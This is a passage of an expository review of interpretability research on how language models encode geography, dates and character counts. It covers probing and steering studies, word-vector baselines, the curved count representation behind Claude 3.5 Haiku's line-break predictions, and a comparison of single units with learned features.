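Gurnee and Tegmark tested one time unit more directly by intervening on its activation. The unit, in the smallest model, had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of artworks. They gave the model sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19", so that the next token would determine the decade. Holding the unit at different values changed the predicted decade for all three works. For comparison, they ran the same test on nine random units from that layer. The time unit can influence the predicted date, but the test doesn't show how much the model relies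 on it at its usual activations.

They also set two space units and two time units to zero, one at a time, and listed the ten places in a set of Wikipedia articles where each removal raised the loss most. For one space unit, all ten were about climate. The largest increase, 2.1, corresponds to a roughly eightfold drop in the probability of the correct token. Several of the ten for the other space unit were sentences that should end in "Europe". The first list could be explained by a unit that encodes latitude or by one that responds to tropical weather. The ten worst cases are also weak evidence of a unit's average effect.

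Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a model might not use information that a probe can read from it. They also expect superposition to spread most features over many units, which would make single units the wrong level of analysis. They consider a single unit's fit a lower bound on what the model represents.

### Tests of whether models use the coordinates

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested whether two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, use the spatial information they encode. They changed the models' activity for a city's name so that a probe's estimate of the city's coordinates became more or less accurate. The models got better at predicting the city's country when the estimate became more accurate, and worse when it became less accurate.

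This shows that the activity the probe reads affects the answer. But a coordinate probe may rely partly on features for countries. If so, moving the probe's estimate towards the true location would strengthen the feature for the right country, and the prediction would improve even if the model never used coordinates.

Longitude also wraps around, which an ordinary squared error does not account for. Chen and colleagues therefore also trained probes to minimise distance along the Earth's surface. This separated the countries on GPT-Neo's map much more clearly. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) also treats longitude as a loop, but recovers only approximate locations.

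*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) tests how models represent the positions of objects relative to each other. The researchers steered those positions within a three-dimensional subspace and checked whether the model's answers changed to match. Steering succeeded in all 100 cases for each of "above", "below" and "left", but in 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind". If the model used the subspace as a map, steering should work about equally well in opposite directions. The gap between "in front" and "behind" suggests that the model does not use the third dimension as a map.

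### How much comes from word statistics

Place names also carry geographic information before any network processes them, because neighbouring places tend to appear with the same words. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the probe experiments with static word vectors such as GloVe, which reflect only which words appear near each other. The average of the word vectors in a name predicted a place's coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and a person's year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57.

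Llama-2 did considerably better, but mostly at putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or century, every method ordered the places or people poorly. Part of the remaining advantage came from identifying which place or person a name refers to. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which remove that ambiguity, matched the smallest Llama-2 model on year of death.

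The static vectors serve a purpose similar to testing whether an equally simple function can extract a variable from the input. By that standard, much of the coordinate code is not evidence of a learned world model. Barenholtz does not address the space and time units.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why such vectors have an orderly shape. Suppose that how often two months appear together, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. The table of these associations then has sines and cosines as its eigenvectors, and word vectors are built from the largest eigenvectors. The months therefore lie on a circle, with smaller ripples from waves that repeat two, three or more times a year. If associations fade exponentially with distance, the variance of the wave that repeats n times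 is proportional to

1 / (1 + π²n²σ²),

where σ is the distance over which they fade, on a scale where the whole year has length 2. With σ = 1, the second wave has 27 per cent of the first one's variance.

Years do not wrap around, so their representations form an open, rippled curve. The longest wave rises from one end to the other, so a linear probe can use it to estimate a rough date, and shorter waves make the estimate more precise. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word vectors and in large language models. The circle of months remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, because many other words also vary with the season.

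### Counting characters in a line

Some useful quantities have no words to name their values. In text with a fixed line width, a writer starts a new line when the next word would not fit. To predict these breaks, a language model needs the number of characters since the last break, but its input identifies tokens without giving their lengths.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

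The researchers averaged the residual stream for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variance. A linear probe applied after an early layer still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985.

They also trained a sparse dictionary, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten of its learned features, which are directions in the network's activity rather than individual units, had bump-shaped tuning to the character count. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between 45 and 65. The bumps were wider at higher counts, and usually two overlapped. Blending the two active features approximates a point on the curve, so the ten features and the curve describe the same code.

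A curve that bends through a few dimensions can represent 150 counts and keep neighbouring counts distinguishable. A straight line would be a poor code because high counts would need very large activity to keep neighbours apart, and the model rescales its activity between layers, which removes such differences in size. Giving each count its own dimension would use 150 dimensions.

The bending also makes distant counts partly similar. Suppose that values lie on a loop, encoded in five dimensions by a constant and by the sine and cosine of the angle and of twice the angle, all with equal weight. The similarity of two values an angle d apart is then

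(1 + 2 cos d + 2 cos 2d) / 5.

It falls from 1 to 0 at 72 degrees, reaches −0.25 near 104 degrees and rises to 0.2 at 180 degrees. Gurnee and colleagues found this "ringing" in the model's activity and showed that it arises whenever many values are packed into few dimensions.

### From the count to the line break

The model builds and uses the count in four steps:

1. **Count the characters.** Several attention heads in the first layer each estimate the count roughly, from the number of tokens since the last break and their lengths. Each head's output is nearly a straight line, but their sum is curved. Five of these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Heads in the next layer refine it.
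2. **Find the line width.** The token for each earlier line break carries the length of the line it ended, on a similar curve.
3. **Compare the two.** "Boundary heads" respond when the count is slightly less than the width.
4. **Check the next word.** Near the output, the number of characters remaining and the length of the likely next word lie in perpendicular subspaces. A weighted sum can therefore compare them.

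The third step shows why the curve is useful. An attention head scores an earlier token by multiplying a list of numbers from the current token by a list from the earlier token. If the lists held only the raw count i and the raw width k, the score would be proportional to ik. That product is 1,800 for 40 characters in a line of 45 and 9,000 for 90 characters in a line of 100, so a high score would not mean that the end of the line was near.

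Now suppose that both numbers are points on a circle, with 2 degrees for each character. A head can rotate the count by 10 degrees before comparing, which gives the score

cos(2°(k − i) − 10°).

This is highest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the line width. The peak is broad, but the extra dimensions of the real curve can sharpen it. The researchers found that the boundary heads shift one curve along the other in this way. One head alone responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but each head has a different offset, so the combined output of three heads separates all the values.

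### Interventions on the count

In one early layer, Gurnee and colleagues removed the subspace that holds the count. The loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. For comparison, they also removed a random subspace of the same size.

They then changed the count itself. In one prompt, the last line had 42 characters and a limit of 50, so the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. For any other count c, they replaced the activity h with

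h − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where μ_c is the average activity for that count. Making this change within the six dimensions, at three early layers and the last two tokens, was enough to alter whether the model predicted a break. Changing the represented number of remaining characters also worked. Because the replacement values come from the curve, these edits avoid much of the unrealistic activity that steering along a straight line can create.

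Some of the counting heads also respond to the symbols "@@", which mark the start of a section in records of changes to code. The last test changed only the text, inserting "@@" into the prompt without changing the length of the line. This drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of 180 other character pairs had only a moderate effect, and pairs that diverted more attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

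Together, these tests are strong evidence that the model uses the count. They leave some details open, such as how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width. Because the tests changed subspaces and attention, they also do not show whether any single unit carries the count.

The count is a property of the text, not a physical state. Like a heading, it is a running total, but it sums token lengths instead of turns, and a transformer can look back at the earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to hold the total in memory. Curved codes and bump-shaped tuning can therefore develop without a body, a room or physical motion. A network may need only to distinguish many ordered values in a few dimensions and compare them. The bumps may partly be an artifact of the analysis, because a sparse dictionary tends to cut a curve into pieces. Dictionaries of different sizes did find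 similar bumps, though some features also split according to line width.

### Units compared with learned features

Researchers adopted learned features because they expected single units to be hard to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether learned features are necessary. In the main task, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents".

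They estimated how much each unit contributed to the choice by multiplying the change in its activation, when the subject switched between singular and plural, by a simplified gradient of the output. They kept the highest-scoring units and fixed all the others at their average activations. If m is the model's preference for the correct verb, the score for the kept units is

faithfulness = (m_kept − m_none) / (m_full − m_none),

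where m_none is the preference with every unit fixed. A score of 1 means that the kept units reproduce the full preference. Fixing only those units should also remove it.

About 200 units nearly passed both tests, roughly the same as the number of sparse autoencoder features needed. Results for two Gemma-2 models were similar. Earlier comparisons had used the feedforward networks' outputs, which are weighted sums of the units. Circuits built from those outputs needed about 100 times as many components, as one would expect if the activation function favours the units' own axes. With an older method of estimating contributions, the units did somewhat worse than the autoencoder features.

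Single units could have large effects. For questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", rescaling one unit changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 examples.

The task that came closest to involving a continuous quantity was adding two numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit of the sum, Arora and colleagues found units whose estimated contribution separated sums with that digit from the rest almost perfectly. A search for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 found nothing comparable, so the last-digit result is unlikely to be a chance finding from searching many units. A last-digit unit's contribution repeats every 10 along the number line, much as a grid module's activity repeats along a corridor, so the unit cannot identify the sum by itself. The units for the tens digit were noisier and may instead track the approximate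 size of the sum.

These results weaken the claim that single units are the wrong level of description, but they do not show that one unit carries one variable. A variable spread evenly over 200 units would also produce a circuit of 200 units, and each of those units could do something unrelated in other sentences. The comparison also depends on how good the autoencoders are.

The curve in the line-breaking study lies in a different part of the network, the residual stream, where single coordinates have no special status. Attention heads do most of the counting and comparing. The feedforward layers could still contain sharply tuned units. Arora and colleagues tested verb forms, facts and whole numbers, but not line breaking. Applying their method to line breaking and plotting the selected units' activations against the character count would show whether individual units also have bump-shaped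 tuning.
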